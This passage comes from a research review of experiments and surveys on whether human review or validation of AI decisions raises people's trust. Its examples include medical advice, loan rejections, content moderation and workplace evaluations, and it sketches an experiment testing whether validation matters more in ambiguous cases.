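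Knowing about AI doesn't remove the effect of a label either. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) tested a sample with high AI literacy. Participants trusted AI-written text more than human-written text (3.85 against 3.62), but they trusted text slightly more when it was labeled as human, regardless of who wrote it (3.80 against 3.67, d of about 0.2).

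*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, of whom 67% said they verify outputs and 37% said they trust them. Someone who checks everything may not care whether a stranger has checked it first. But users can verify a chatbot's summary of an article far more easily than its reading of an X-ray, so they may still want an expert to check the outputs they can't judge.

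## Why would a human's approval raise trust?

A human's approval probably raises trust for several reasons. People expect a human to catch some of the AI's errors, but many also want someone who will notice their circumstances, listen to their arguments and answer for the result. The distinction between these reasons matters most in ambiguous cases, because a person can still listen to an argument or take responsibility even when they can't judge the case any better than the AI.

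### Catching errors

For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who rent their homes to tourists about an AI system that Amsterdam had designed to help find illegal holiday rentals. Eight said that civil servants could correct the AI's mistakes. One pointed out that databases can be out of date, so someone has to check.

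The researchers then ran an experiment with 223 people. In one version, the AI evaluated a reported property, and the city sent a warning letter if the AI judged the rental illegal. In the other, the AI only screened the property, and a civil servant evaluated its output and decided whether to send the letter. Participants rated the decision-maker higher when a civil servant was involved, on ability (a d of about 1.4, converted from the reported effect size), integrity (1.1) and benevolence, meaning goodwill towards the people affected (0.9).

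These gains are larger than any in the earlier experiments where each person saw one version. One likely reason is that participants saw a diagram of the procedure and a worked example, which made the human's role clear. The ability questions also covered how well the decision-maker adapts to changing conditions, and people may credit a human with that without expecting fewer errors.

The civil servant also raised perceived fairness by 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. Yurrita and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through another measure. Perceived ability accounted for the whole gain in fairness when they analysed it alone, and so did perceived integrity. They can't both be the entire reason, so the two ratings must overlap a lot, perhaps because people who liked the procedure rated everything about it more highly. The experiment is consistent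 with people expecting a human to catch errors, but it can't isolate the effect of that expectation.

Catching errors can't fully explain why a human's approval would raise trust. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants found a machine less fair than an official, even though they thought the two were about equally accurate. Job seekers also didn't value a second look by a human more when the system made more mistakes.

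### Seeing what is particular to the case

Longoni and Bonezzi (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that patients resist medical AI because they worry it will overlook what is particular to them, a concern called "uniqueness neglect". Across a series of studies, people who saw themselves as more unique resisted more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the AI was treating someone else, and when it only supported a human provider's decision.

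The study of AI that supports a human comes closest to testing validation, but descriptions of it differ. The 2019 paper's abstract describes a human who makes the decision with the AI's support. *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) describes human oversight of the AI's decisions. A summary from NYU Stern, Bonezzi's business school, describes an AI provider that offered additional input from a physician, and quotes Bonezzi recommending that physicians "verify and endorse" what the AI suggests. Someone who endorses a recommendation does less than someone who makes the decision, and Schaffernak and colleagues' eye-clinic experiments suggest that patients care about the difference. The study is therefore better evidence about doctors who use AI than about validators. Most later experiments found that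 people trust even those doctors somewhat less than doctors who work alone.

Other advantages can also outweigh people's resistance to medical AI. Pezzo and Beckstead pointed out that participants in the 2019 studies chose the AI when it clearly outperformed the human. Longoni and colleagues agreed, and replied that they had only claimed people prefer humans when all else is equal. In one of their studies, people chose among providers that varied in cost, accuracy and whether they were human or automated. Whether the provider was human mattered most, with accuracy a close second, although accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%. People valued an automated provider at −30 on average, with a standard deviation of 52. If those values follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants preferred the automated provider.

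If patients worry mainly that AI will overlook what is unique about them, a doctor's review should add little when the advice is for somebody else. That could be why a doctor's review didn't raise ratings in the digital advice experiments by Reis, Reis and Kunde, where the questions came from strangers. But participants still rated a doctor's own advice as more reliable, so this worry can't explain all of their distrust of AI advice.

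Eight of the Amsterdam interviewees thought that civil servants would try to understand the "shades" of a case, and three wanted empathy and politeness from a human. In the experiment, however, having a civil servant make the decision raised the average rating of the city's benevolence toward owners only from −1.7 to −0.5 on a scale from −3 to 3. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that citizens may judge public authorities harshly because they can't take their business elsewhere.

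### Someone to hold responsible

Unlike an AI, a human validator can be blamed, sued or dismissed. This could raise trust in two ways. Patients may expect fewer errors because they think a doctor whose licence is at risk will check carefully. Or they may want someone to answer for a bad outcome, even if nobody could have prevented it.

Interviews offer some evidence that people want to know who is responsible. In a second analysis of the Amsterdam interviews, Yurrita and co-authors found that people wanted clear attribution of responsibility, as well as help understanding and contesting decisions. Most patients in the radiology focus groups also said they would accept AI only if radiologists were responsible.

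Experiments give this explanation less support. Participants in Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues' study were no less concerned about liability for mistakes when a physician checked the AI's recommendations than when the AI worked alone. Adding a physician may have made it less clear whether the doctor, the clinic or the software company would be liable. None of these studies varied the validator's liability while keeping the check itself the same, so responsibility remains a plausible explanation that has not been directly tested. Organisations can also abuse responsibility, since a person with no real power to change a decision can still take the blame for it.

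### Someone to persuade or ask for reasons

In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) asked why people who receive an algorithm's decision usually want a human to review it. They theorised that people want to improve their chances of a favourable outcome and see a human as easier to influence than another algorithm. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants also valued interacting with the reviewer because it let them influence the decision and make sure the reviewer understood them.

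On this account, people may want a human reviewer precisely because a human is less consistent than a machine and can be persuaded. One of the Amsterdam interviewees acknowledged that owners might lie to a civil servant, but still wanted to give the owners "a chance to at least defend and argue." The same flexibility would worry people who expect others to be better at persuading officials, as disadvantaged groups seemed to with China's Health Code.

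Automated systems can explain their decisions, and good reasons may remove much of the human's advantage. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) found that people judged identical assessments less favourably when they came from an algorithm. But when Kuehl and co-authors gave 200 people the same thorough explanation of a high-stakes decision, participants rated the automated system as fairer than the human decision-maker. In Henning and Langenbach's study of letters from German authorities, specific reasons also removed most of the advantage of a human signature.

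### What oversight adds to reasons and appeals

A human who oversees a decision, an explanation of it and a right to appeal often come together, so it is hard to know which of them reassures people. Yurrita Semperena and colleagues varied all three separately in their 2023 experiment on loans. All 267 participants read that a bank had rejected an online application from someone called Kim, who wanted the money for either a house or a holiday. The rest of the story varied at random:

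- **Explanation.** Half the participants learned how much each piece of information had counted and what would have led the bank to approve the loan.
- **Oversight.** Half learned that a bank employee checks the decision when the algorithm's confidence is low. The others learned that the process was fully automated.
- **Appeal.** A third learned that Kim couldn't contest the rejection. A third learned that Kim could object and send more information to the same decision-maker, and a third that Kim could ask for a completely new decision by a human who hadn't been involved before.

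Explanations strongly raised ratings of how well the bank had informed Kim, and the right to appeal strongly raised ratings of the procedure's fairness. Once the researchers accounted for both, oversight had no detectable effect on those fairness ratings (p = 0.95). In a Bayesian analysis, the results were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. The result didn't depend on whether Kim could appeal or on what the loan was for. If anything, participants thought a process with oversight was slightly less consistent and more biased.

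With about 133 people on each side of the comparison, the margin of error on d is around ±0.24, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from this kind of oversight but not a gain of 0.13, the gain Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found for an official who looks at only some cases. The experiment also measured fairness, not trust. Part of the benefit of appeals is almost true by definition, because one of the seven questions about the procedure was whether Kim could appeal.

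The written comments make the result more puzzling, because 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not the process included oversight. Some thought Kim's application was borderline and wanted a person to check such cases. An employee who checks the algorithm's low-confidence decisions does almost exactly that, yet mentioning the employee didn't make the procedure seem fairer.

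The researchers suggest that people see a decision-maker as either human or not, and that an algorithm with occasional supervision still counts as not human. Their later Amsterdam experiment fits this, since the procedure seemed much fairer when a civil servant decided every case. This difference in the human's role explains the results better than a lack of explanations and appeals does. If a human mattered only as a substitute for these, oversight should have helped in the loan experiment when Kim had no right to appeal, but it didn't help even then.

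The right to appeal didn't fully satisfy people either. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's opportunity to express a view at −1.8 without an appeal, −0.8 when Kim could send more information and −0.7 when Kim could ask for a new human decision. Many wanted Kim to be able to discuss the rejection with someone at the bank.

### Control held by the user or by someone else

People are much more willing to use an AI's output when they can control it, even if that control is limited. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 real students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100, and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that was off by 17.5 points on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared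 with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

In a second experiment, with 816 people, the researchers varied how far participants could adjust the model.

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model | Average change they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
| 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
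| 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

Catching errors can't easily explain why people prefer a model they can adjust. Someone who may move each forecast by only 2 points can reduce the average error from 17.5 to 15.5 at best, yet almost as many people chose this option as chose one allowing 10-point adjustments. People seem to have wanted some control over the result, without caring much about how much they had. Those who could adjust the forecasts also earned more, mainly because more of them used the model, which was better than their own guesses.

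This doesn't show that a stranger's control has the same effect. A user who adjusts a forecast knows exactly what they did, while a patient has to trust that the doctor checked the AI's output. The effect on people's view of the AI may also differ. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could modify the model's forecasts were more likely to believe the model was superior and to choose it again. In the personnel experiments by Kares and colleagues, having an employee share the work with the system raised trust in the arrangement but not in the system.

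Zysk and colleagues' hiring experiment is the only one here that tested both kinds of control, and people gave the AI's advice about the same weight under each. The margin of error on the difference is about 0.2 either way, so the two may be equally effective or one may be much better.

Compensatory control theory, which the psychologist Aaron Kay and colleagues set out in 2008, offers a reason why someone else's control might be enough. It holds that people who feel they lack control over their lives put more faith in outside powers, such as a government or a god, that seem to keep things in order. A patient who can't judge a diagnosis might similarly be comforted to know that a trusted doctor is in charge. If so, a validator should reassure people most when they feel powerless, and not at all when they distrust the validator. Lyons and colleagues' related finding about the desire for control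 concerns people who want to influence the reviewer, not people who are content to leave control to someone else. The studies here don't test the theory directly. A direct test would make some participants feel less in control before they rate a checked and an unchecked output.

### Familiarity

Finally, a human's approval may raise trust because people are used to human decisions. Yurrita and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred the kind of decision-maker, human or algorithmic, that they had more experience with.

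Familiarity can also give people a false sense of understanding. Nature Human Behaviour's *Understanding resistance to medical AI* (2021) summarises research by Cadario and colleagues, who found that patients see algorithms as a "black box" but overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. Brief interventions that made people feel they understood medical AI increased their willingness to use it. A doctor's approval might therefore reassure patients partly because they think they understand how doctors reason.

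Familiarity doesn't seem to be the main reason. If it were, almost any human would raise trust, and what the human did wouldn't matter much, but it mattered a good deal in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment. Police officers are also more familiar than most algorithms, yet not everyone prefers them.

### What the explanations predict for ambiguous cases

The explanations lead to different expectations about ambiguous cases.

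| Why people might value the approval | Expected gain in ambiguous cases | Must people think the human is more accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| The human catches errors | Larger only if people think humans do better on such cases | Yes |
| The human sees what is particular to the case | Larger if the doubt comes from unusual personal circumstances | Yes, at least about those circumstances |
| Someone is responsible | Present, but perhaps smaller if nobody could call the decision wrong | No |
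| Someone will listen or give reasons | Larger, because an argument is more likely to change a close decision | No |
| A trusted person is in control | Larger if the uncertainty makes people feel powerless | No |
| Humans are familiar | About the same as in clear cases | No |

If people trust validated outputs because they expect humans to catch errors, ambiguity could raise or lower that trust. An AI makes more mistakes on hard cases, but a human finds them harder too. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI is right in 95% of clear cases, and the validator corrects 60% of its mistakes and wrongly overrules 1% of its correct answers. Checking fixes 3% of clear cases and introduces errors in about 1%, a gain of 2 percentage points. In ambiguous cases, suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and the validator corrects 40% of its mistakes but overrules 10% of its correct answers. Checking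 then fixes 12% of cases and introduces errors in 7%, a gain of 5 points. If the validator instead overrules 20% of the correct answers, checking makes the results 2 points worse. Trust depends on what people believe these rates are, and they may well believe that humans are better at hard cases when they aren't.

Some questions have no agreed standard, such as whether to stop lending money to a brother, so a human reviewer may have no error to catch. If a human's approval still raises trust in the AI's advice on such questions, people must value something else about human review, such as the chance to talk the matter over.

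The value of a reviewer who can be persuaded also depends on which side of the decision someone is on. A loan applicant just below the cut-off gains from a reviewer who listens, while someone competing with others for a daycare place might prefer that nobody could argue with the system. If people value reviewers because they can be persuaded, the loan applicant should trust a human review of a borderline case more than the person competing for daycare does. If both expect the human to catch errors, they should trust it about equally.

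## Does human validation matter more when the case is ambiguous?

Nobody knows, because no published experiment seems to have compared validated and unvalidated AI on both clear and ambiguous cases. The closest evidence comes from content moderation, where many posts only arguably break the rules and platforms often combine AI with human reviewers. Some researchers have varied how ambiguous a comment was, and others have varied whether a human and an AI moderated together. Their results suggest that people doubt an AI moderator more when a comment is ambiguous, but do not suggest that adding a human removes the doubt.

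### Clear and ambiguous harassment

Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022), in *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, built a simulated social network for sharing pictures of food. Their 397 participants believed they were testing a new platform, but the other users were bots. Participants logged in at least twice a day for two days, and each day they saw a comment with a notice calling it harassment. Some saw plainly harsh comments, and others saw ambiguous ones. The notice attributed the decision to an automated system, attributed it to other users, or gave no source. Participants then rated how much they trusted the decisions and how accountable the system was, meaning whether it acted in its users' best interests.

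People trusted the decisions less when they came from the AI than when they came from other users, and thought the system less accountable. Accounts of the experiment differ on how far this depended on ambiguity. Ozanne and colleagues write in their abstract that the gap appeared "especially" for ambiguous comments. A Cornell University press release on Newswise reports it "only" for ambiguous comments, with trust about equal when the harassment was clear. Unitary, which sells moderation tools, uses "only" for accountability but not for trust in its research summary *Human vs. Machine*. So people probably thought the AI less accountable only when comments were ambiguous. The trust gap was larger for ambiguous comments and may or may not have existed for clear ones.

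The experiment was too small to settle the point. With six groups of about 66 people each, the margin of error on the difference between any two groups is around ±0.34 standard deviations. The researchers would probably have found no significant difference even if trust in the AI for clear harassment had been 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations lower than trust in other users.

Participants rated the AI's decisions as fair as everyone else's and agreed with them about as often, so they don't seem to have thought the AI misjudged these comments. Ozanne and colleagues suggest that people accept a machine's judgement in clear cases, but that ambiguity reminds them it might make mistakes and makes them wonder whose interests and values it reflects. A validator who catches errors could address the first worry. Addressing the second would require people to trust the validator's values, which they might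 not if the validator works for the platform.

The humans in this experiment were fellow users, but platforms usually pay people to check what their AI has flagged. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Christina Pan and colleagues showed US Facebook users decisions on real posts and attributed the decisions to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. According to Unitary, the 100 participants rated contractors and algorithms about equally overall, though they considered algorithms more impartial and contractors more trustworthy. They rated expert panels most legitimate. A contractor's approval might therefore add less to the perceived legitimacy of an AI's decision than an expert's would.

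Ozanne and colleagues also didn't test an AI whose decisions a person had checked. Their results suggest that a validator has more room to raise trust in ambiguous cases, but in the medical experiments a doctor's check closed a little under half of the trust gap between AI and doctor in one case and none of it in another. If people trusted an AI moderator less than a human by a d of 0.1 for clear comments and 0.5 for ambiguous ones, a validator who closed half the gap would add 0.05 in clear cases and 0.25 in ambiguous ones, while a validator who closed none of it would add nothing in either.

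### Hate speech and swearing

A platform might conclude that it needs human reviewers for content that calls for interpretation. *Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of this idea on 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Each participant saw a post that contained either profanity or hate speech, and then a notice that either a human moderator or an algorithm had removed it. The researchers expected people to prefer the human for hate speech, because software can recognise swear words without context but often can't tell whether a remark is hateful.

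Participants trusted the human and algorithmic moderators about equally overall, and the kind of content did not change this. On a seven-point scale, trust in the human relative to the algorithm was only 0.04 points higher for hate speech than for profanity, with a margin of error of about 0.18.

This result is compatible with that of Ozanne and colleagues if the ambiguity of the individual comment matters and its category doesn't. Gonçalves and colleagues had tested ten posts in advance and chosen the two that people found easiest to tell apart, so their hate speech was unmistakably hateful. Participants rated removing the hate speech as fairer than removing the profanity, by 0.8 to 1.2 points depending on the country, and saw that the algorithm's decision was defensible. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people trust an AI moderator about as much as a human one in clear cases,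 which favours the accounts of the simulated network that say "only" over those that say "especially". Gonçalves and colleagues note that differences might emerge where the right outcome is uncertain.

### Moderation by a human and an AI together

Two experiments included a hybrid condition. In *When AI moderates online content* (2022), Maria Molina and Shyam Sundar report on 676 people, apparently the same American sample in which people who distrusted other humans more tended to trust AI more. Each participant judged a decision attributed to an AI, a human or both. A third received no explanation, a third saw the words that had counted towards the decision, and the rest saw those words and could suggest their own.

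Participants trusted the AI as much as the human on average, though this again depended on whether they thought machines were accurate or blind to nuance. Letting people suggest words also raised trust. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, participants who added their own words trusted the AI as much as a human editor. Adding words gives users control, like the adjustable forecasts in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, so this finding doesn't show that checks by a stranger have the same effect.

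It's less clear whether having a human and an AI decide together raised trust. Unitary reports that it did, but the paper's abstract mentions only the gain from users' feedback. With about 225 people for each source, the study had nearly a 90% chance of detecting a gain of d = 0.3, so a human's involvement probably raised trust by less than that, if at all. Participants in the hybrid condition also learned little about the human's role. They saw the human's and the AI's icons side by side, which didn't show who checked whom.

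Wang and Kim (2023) asked 478 people about hate speech removed by an AI, a human or the two working together. People found the decisions equally trustworthy and accepted them equally readily in all three cases. With about 160 people per group, the margin of error on the effect size (d) is roughly ±0.22, so human involvement may have increased trust a little but probably not a lot.

Explanations changed this result only for hate speech about Muslims. When the removal came with a reason, people trusted the joint decision more than the human's decision alone, which made them more willing to accept it. For hate speech about gay people, the effect wasn't significant. Differences like this can easily arise by chance when researchers split a few hundred people by moderator, explanation and target. A review, *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, apparently describes the finding without limiting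 it to hate speech about Muslims, which makes it sound more general than it is.

The comparison also shows only that adding an AI to a human may help when there is an explanation, whereas judging validation requires testing the effect of adding a human to an AI. Gonçalves and colleagues found that giving a specific reason raised trust in the human moderator by 0.24 points more than trust in the algorithm. This was one of dozens of estimates and only just significant, but it hints that people may find a human's reasons more convincing than a machine's.

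Neither Molina and Sundar nor Wang and Kim varied how ambiguous the posts were. Their results could mean that validators don't matter, or that validators matter only in ambiguous cases and most of the posts were clear.

Other researchers have found stronger preferences for humans. Barr's *Tackling misleading incivility online* reports that people trusted human moderators more than AI overall. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* (2023), an American survey experiment about several uses of AI, people trusted AI least when it replaced human judgement in moderating social media. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) cites some researchers who found that people prefer human moderators and others who found no difference in trust, fairness or transparency. These findings may differ partly because the cases differ. Someone asked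 about AI moderation in general can imagine it making a terrible mistake, while someone who sees an AI remove an obviously hateful post has little to object to.

### When the public disagrees with the validator

Another problem with ambiguous cases is that many people will think the validator got them wrong. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, measured how often this happens with real comments from the news site AOL. OpenWeb, which runs AOL's comment sections, uses an AI system that either publishes a comment immediately and sends it to a professional moderator for checking, or holds it until a human approves it. The professional then makes the final decision. Only the held comments are validated in the strict sense.

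OpenWeb asked 863 registered users whether to keep or remove each of ten comments, two in each of five categories: violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexually explicit content, and doxxing (exposing someone's private information). The users didn't know what the AI or the professionals had decided. They voted to keep the comment in 66% of their 8,588 decisions. The AI had published seven of the ten comments, and the professionals had approved five.

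The users agreed with the AI in 64.7% of their decisions and with the professionals in 54.3%. Even someone who kept a random 66% of comments would have agreed with the AI in about 56% of cases and with the professionals in 50%. Still, 523 users agreed more often with the AI, and only 118 with the professionals.

The AI and the professionals disagreed about four of the ten comments:

| Comment | AI | Professional moderator | Users who would keep it |
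|---|---|---|---|
| Doxxing | Published | Blocked | 78% |
| Sexually explicit | Published | Blocked | 67% |
| Hate speech | Published | Blocked | 58% |
| Hate speech | Held for approval | Approved | 50% |

The users' greater agreement with the AI comes entirely from the first three rows. On the six comments where the AI and the professional made the same decision, users who agreed with one also agreed with the other, and on the last comment in the table users were evenly split. Barnoy gives a narrow 95% interval for the difference, from 9 to 11 percentage points, but it accounts only for uncertainty about which users answered. A different set of ten comments could have produced a quite different result, or even the opposite one, so the number of decisions makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

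The users' reasons suggest that they mostly disagreed with the professionals about where to draw the line. When they voted to keep a comment, 38% of the time they said it wasn't toxic, and 35% of the time they said it was toxic but not enough to justify removing it. They appealed to free speech in another 8% of cases and complained about missing context in fewer than 2%. The professionals may have seen more context than the users, who read each comment without the thread or the article, but that alone doesn't explain the disagreement. A professional moderator applies the company's standard, and many users have a more lenient one, so checking more carefully wouldn't bring their decisions closer.

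Barnoy didn't measure trust, OpenWeb designed and ran the survey itself, and the users were volunteers who answered an email. But the results matter for trust because people judge a moderator largely by whether they like the decision. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the strongest influence on perceived legitimacy was whether the participant agreed with the outcome. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) reports, from three experiments, that people's views of an AI's moral verdicts depended about as much on whether the verdicts fitted their own moral and political values as on their general attitude to AI.

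When a case is clear, nearly everyone agrees with a sensible decision, whoever made it, but when opinion is evenly split, about half the public will disagree with whatever the validator decides. Human approval could still help if it leads those people to accept the decision, as people sometimes accept a judge's ruling they think is wrong. But on three of AOL's ten comments, most users preferred the AI's decision to the human decision that replaced it, so telling them that a human had intervened might well have lowered their trust.

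### Moral judgements with no agreed answer

The AOL users disagreed about how to apply a rule, but sometimes there is no agreed rule to apply. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* reports two experiments on "justified defection", which means refusing to help someone who has behaved selfishly towards others. For example, an employee might refuse to help a colleague who never helps anyone else. Some people see this as a reasonable response to a free rider, and others find it vindictive. Most participants rated the refusal close to neutral, which is direct evidence that the case was ambiguous.

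In the first experiment, participants then saw a human or AI manager judge the employee's behaviour as good or bad. Participants were somewhat less willing to accept a negative judgement, but whether the manager was a human or an AI made no significant difference. So ambiguity alone isn't enough to make people distrust an AI, contrary to what the simulated social network study suggested. Participants in that study were judging a platform's moderation system, and may have worried about whose interests it served. A manager's opinion of one employee may not raise that worry.

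In the second experiment, participants saw two managers who disagreed. Some saw a human and an AI, and others saw two humans or two AIs. Participants preferred the AI's judgement to the human's when the AI approved of the refusal and the human disapproved, but had no preference when the positions were reversed.

The researchers suggest that people read motives into a human's judgement. A human manager who approves may seem to be endorsing revenge, while an AI that approves may seem to be applying a rule. They didn't measure what participants thought of the managers' motives, so this is a guess. A simpler possibility is that participants slightly preferred both the more lenient judgement and the AI. These preferences would add up when the AI was more lenient and cancel out when the human was. Each might be too weak to show up alone, which would explain why participants had no clear preference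 between two humans or two AIs who disagreed.

Either way, the result resembles the AOL one. When the AI was lenient and the human strict, people tended to side with the AI. A validator who rejects an AI's output creates this kind of disagreement, though the people affected usually see only the final result. If an organisation published how often its reviewers overrule the AI, to show that they are doing their job, it would reveal the disagreement, and some people would then side with the AI in cases with no agreed answer.

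The experiments don't test validation directly, because the human and the AI judged the employee separately and didn't review each other's judgments. They also didn't compare the ambiguous case with a clear-cut one, such as an employee who refuses to help a generous colleague for no reason, so they can't show whether ambiguity changed how people responded to the human and the AI.

### The missing experiment

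Testing whether validation matters more in ambiguous cases takes at least four groups. Two would judge a clear case, one told that an AI decided alone and the other told that a human validated the AI's decision. The other two would judge an ambiguous case under the same two conditions. The researchers would then calculate how much trust validation adds in each case and subtract the clear-case result from the ambiguous-case result. Ozanne and colleagues suggested something close to this in 2022, when they proposed studying how users react to humans and AI moderating together.

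Cost is one reason why nobody seems to have done it. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a significant result if the effect is real. For a simple comparison of two groups at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For d = 0.3, this gives about 175 people per group, or 350 in total.

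The formula has a 2 because the comparison involves two averages, each with its own random error. Comparing two gains involves four averages, so the 2 becomes a 4, and the experiment needs twice as many groups, each twice as large. If validation raises trust by d = 0.3 in ambiguous cases and does nothing in clear ones, the experiment needs about 350 people in each of four groups, or 1,400 in total.

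That is the favourable scenario, because it assumes validation has no effect in clear cases. If it raises trust by 0.1 in clear cases and 0.3 in ambiguous ones, the difference between the gains is only 0.2, and the experiment needs about 3,100 people. With 400 people in four groups, roughly the number Ozanne and colleagues recruited, researchers would detect a difference of 0.3 between the gains less than a third of the time. A small experiment that found no difference would therefore be weak evidence that ambiguity doesn't matter.

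Researchers could recruit fewer participants by showing each person both a clear and an ambiguous case, while giving each person only one account of who checked the cases. Differences in temperament between participants would then largely cancel out. If the two ratings correlate at 0.5, about 350 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3. Participants might notice that one case was harder, but they would have no second account of the checking to compare with the first.

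The choice of cases would matter as much as the number of people. If a study used only one clear comment and one ambiguous one, any difference in results might come from something about the comments other than their ambiguity. Researchers could use several of each, chosen by measuring how much people disagree about them. For example, both violence comments in the AOL data concerned the same kind of rule, but 82% of users would have kept one and only 51% the other.

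Each comment should also be shown as kept to some participants and as removed to others. Otherwise the experimenters might choose the decision that most participants favour, and validation would seem more effective than it is when half the public objects. Recording whether each participant agreed with the decision would show whether a human's approval makes people more willing to accept a decision they think is wrong, or only makes them happier with one they already liked.

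## Does validation matter more when the task calls for judgement or the stakes are high?

Human oversight seems to add more legitimacy to important government decisions than to trivial ones. There is less evidence that oversight matters more for tasks that call for judgement. The effects of stakes and judgement are easy to confuse because the two usually vary together. For example, rating an employee's work takes more interpretation than drawing up a shift rota, and a low rating can also keep the employee from being promoted. If people want a manager to check the rating but not the rota, either difference could be the reason.

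### Judgement and routine at work

Lee (2018) reported that Americans trusted an algorithm less than a human manager with tasks that seemed to need "human skills", such as hiring, but about equally with "mechanical" tasks, such as scheduling. Klein, Depping and colleagues (2023), in *Application of artificial intelligence*, adapted this design to compare an AI that acts alone with an AI whose decisions a human checks. Their 221 participants in Germany, with an average age of 32, read about one task of each kind, and the researchers randomly chose the checked or unchecked version each time.

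The judgement task was a performance evaluation. Software rated employees' work over the last quarter, and either an experienced manager reviewed the ratings and corrected them where necessary, or the company adopted them unchanged. In the routine task, software chose customer service employees with spare capacity to work on a sales campaign, and either an expert at the company checked and approved the choices or nobody did. For this task, participants imagined that the software had chosen them while they were still busy with another project. They also rated how strongly they would feel nine negative emotions, such as annoyance, suspicion and stress.

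| Task | Measure | AI alone | AI checked by a human | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance evaluation | Trust | 4.25 | 4.09 | 0.52 |
| Work assignment | Trust | 3.89 | 4.10 | 0.16 |
| Work assignment | Negative emotions | 3.11 | 2.93 | 0.28 |

The check made no significant difference to any of these ratings. For the work assignment, trust was 0.21 points higher with the check (d of about 0.2, margin of error ±0.26), so a modest benefit is possible. For the performance evaluation, trust was slightly lower with the manager's check, and any true gain was probably below d = 0.2, far less than the 0.7 that Kares and colleagues found for shortlists of job applicants.

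Klein and colleagues didn't test whether the effect of checking differed between the tasks, but their averages allow a rough calculation. The check lowered trust by 0.16 points in the evaluation, which was the judgement task, and raised it by 0.21 in the assignment. This difference of 0.37 points is the opposite of what we would expect if human checks mattered more for judgement tasks. If the evaluation ratings varied as much as the assignment ratings, which had a standard deviation of 1.09, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.41 points. The two effects could therefore be equal, but the check is unlikely to have raised trust much more in the evaluation than in the assignment.

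The wording of the scenarios makes this less convincing. All participants read that the company had tested the software and found it intelligent, reliable and transparent, which left a human checker with less to add. In the description of the unchecked work assignment, the sentence "This ensures reliable results" even came straight after the statement that no expert approves the choices. The published text of the unchecked evaluation describes the software as both fully and semi-automatic. The evaluation also used things a computer can count, such as the amount and pace of work and whether employees met their deadlines, so participants may not have thought it took much human skill.

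The emotional reactions are also hard to interpret. In both versions, participants learned that the system had given them extra work "without prior personal consultation". An expert who approves the assignment without asking them has not listened to them, and being listened to is one of the main things people seem to want from a human reviewer. Klein and colleagues also measured emotions only for the work assignment, and a manager's check might do more to calm someone who has just received a poor evaluation.

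Experiments in *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions* (Nagtegaal, 2021) had a different result. In them, 109 Dutch and 126 British public employees rated the procedural justice of managerial decisions about staff, meaning how fair they found the procedure regardless of the outcome. Simple tasks included setting an employee's daily expense allowance, and complex tasks included evaluating an employee's performance. Participants found an algorithm fairer than a manager for simple tasks, but for complex tasks they found decisions involving a manager fairer than automatic ones.

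Accounts of the experiments differ on when combining a manager with an algorithm makes a decision seem fairer. Nagtegaal's abstract states that adding an algorithm to a manager's decision can make it seem fairer in complex cases. Université Laval's French summary, *La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale*, instead reports that the combination seemed fairer in simple cases and did no harm in complex ones. It also reports that employees liked having a manager confirm an algorithm's decision even when the task was simple. In both accounts, the combination did better than the algorithm alone on complex tasks and no worse than the manager alone.

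This is the best evidence that validation matters more when a task calls for judgement, since a manager had a clear advantage over the algorithm only in the complex tasks. But the experiments were small. In the Dutch one, each participant saw only one arrangement of manager and algorithm, so if there were three arrangements, each group had about 36 people and the margin of error on d was nearly ±0.5. The participants also all worked in offices or customer service, so teachers, nurses or police officers might answer differently.

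Nagtegaal and Klein and colleagues both used performance evaluation as the task that needs a human, but only Nagtegaal found that a human helped. This may be because of how much of the job the software could measure. According to Université Laval, algorithms were limited in assessing qualities that are hard to quantify, such as compassion and creativity. The software in the German scenario judged neither. The researchers also measured different things, and people may find a manager's involvement fairer without trusting the result more.

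### Tasks that seem subjective

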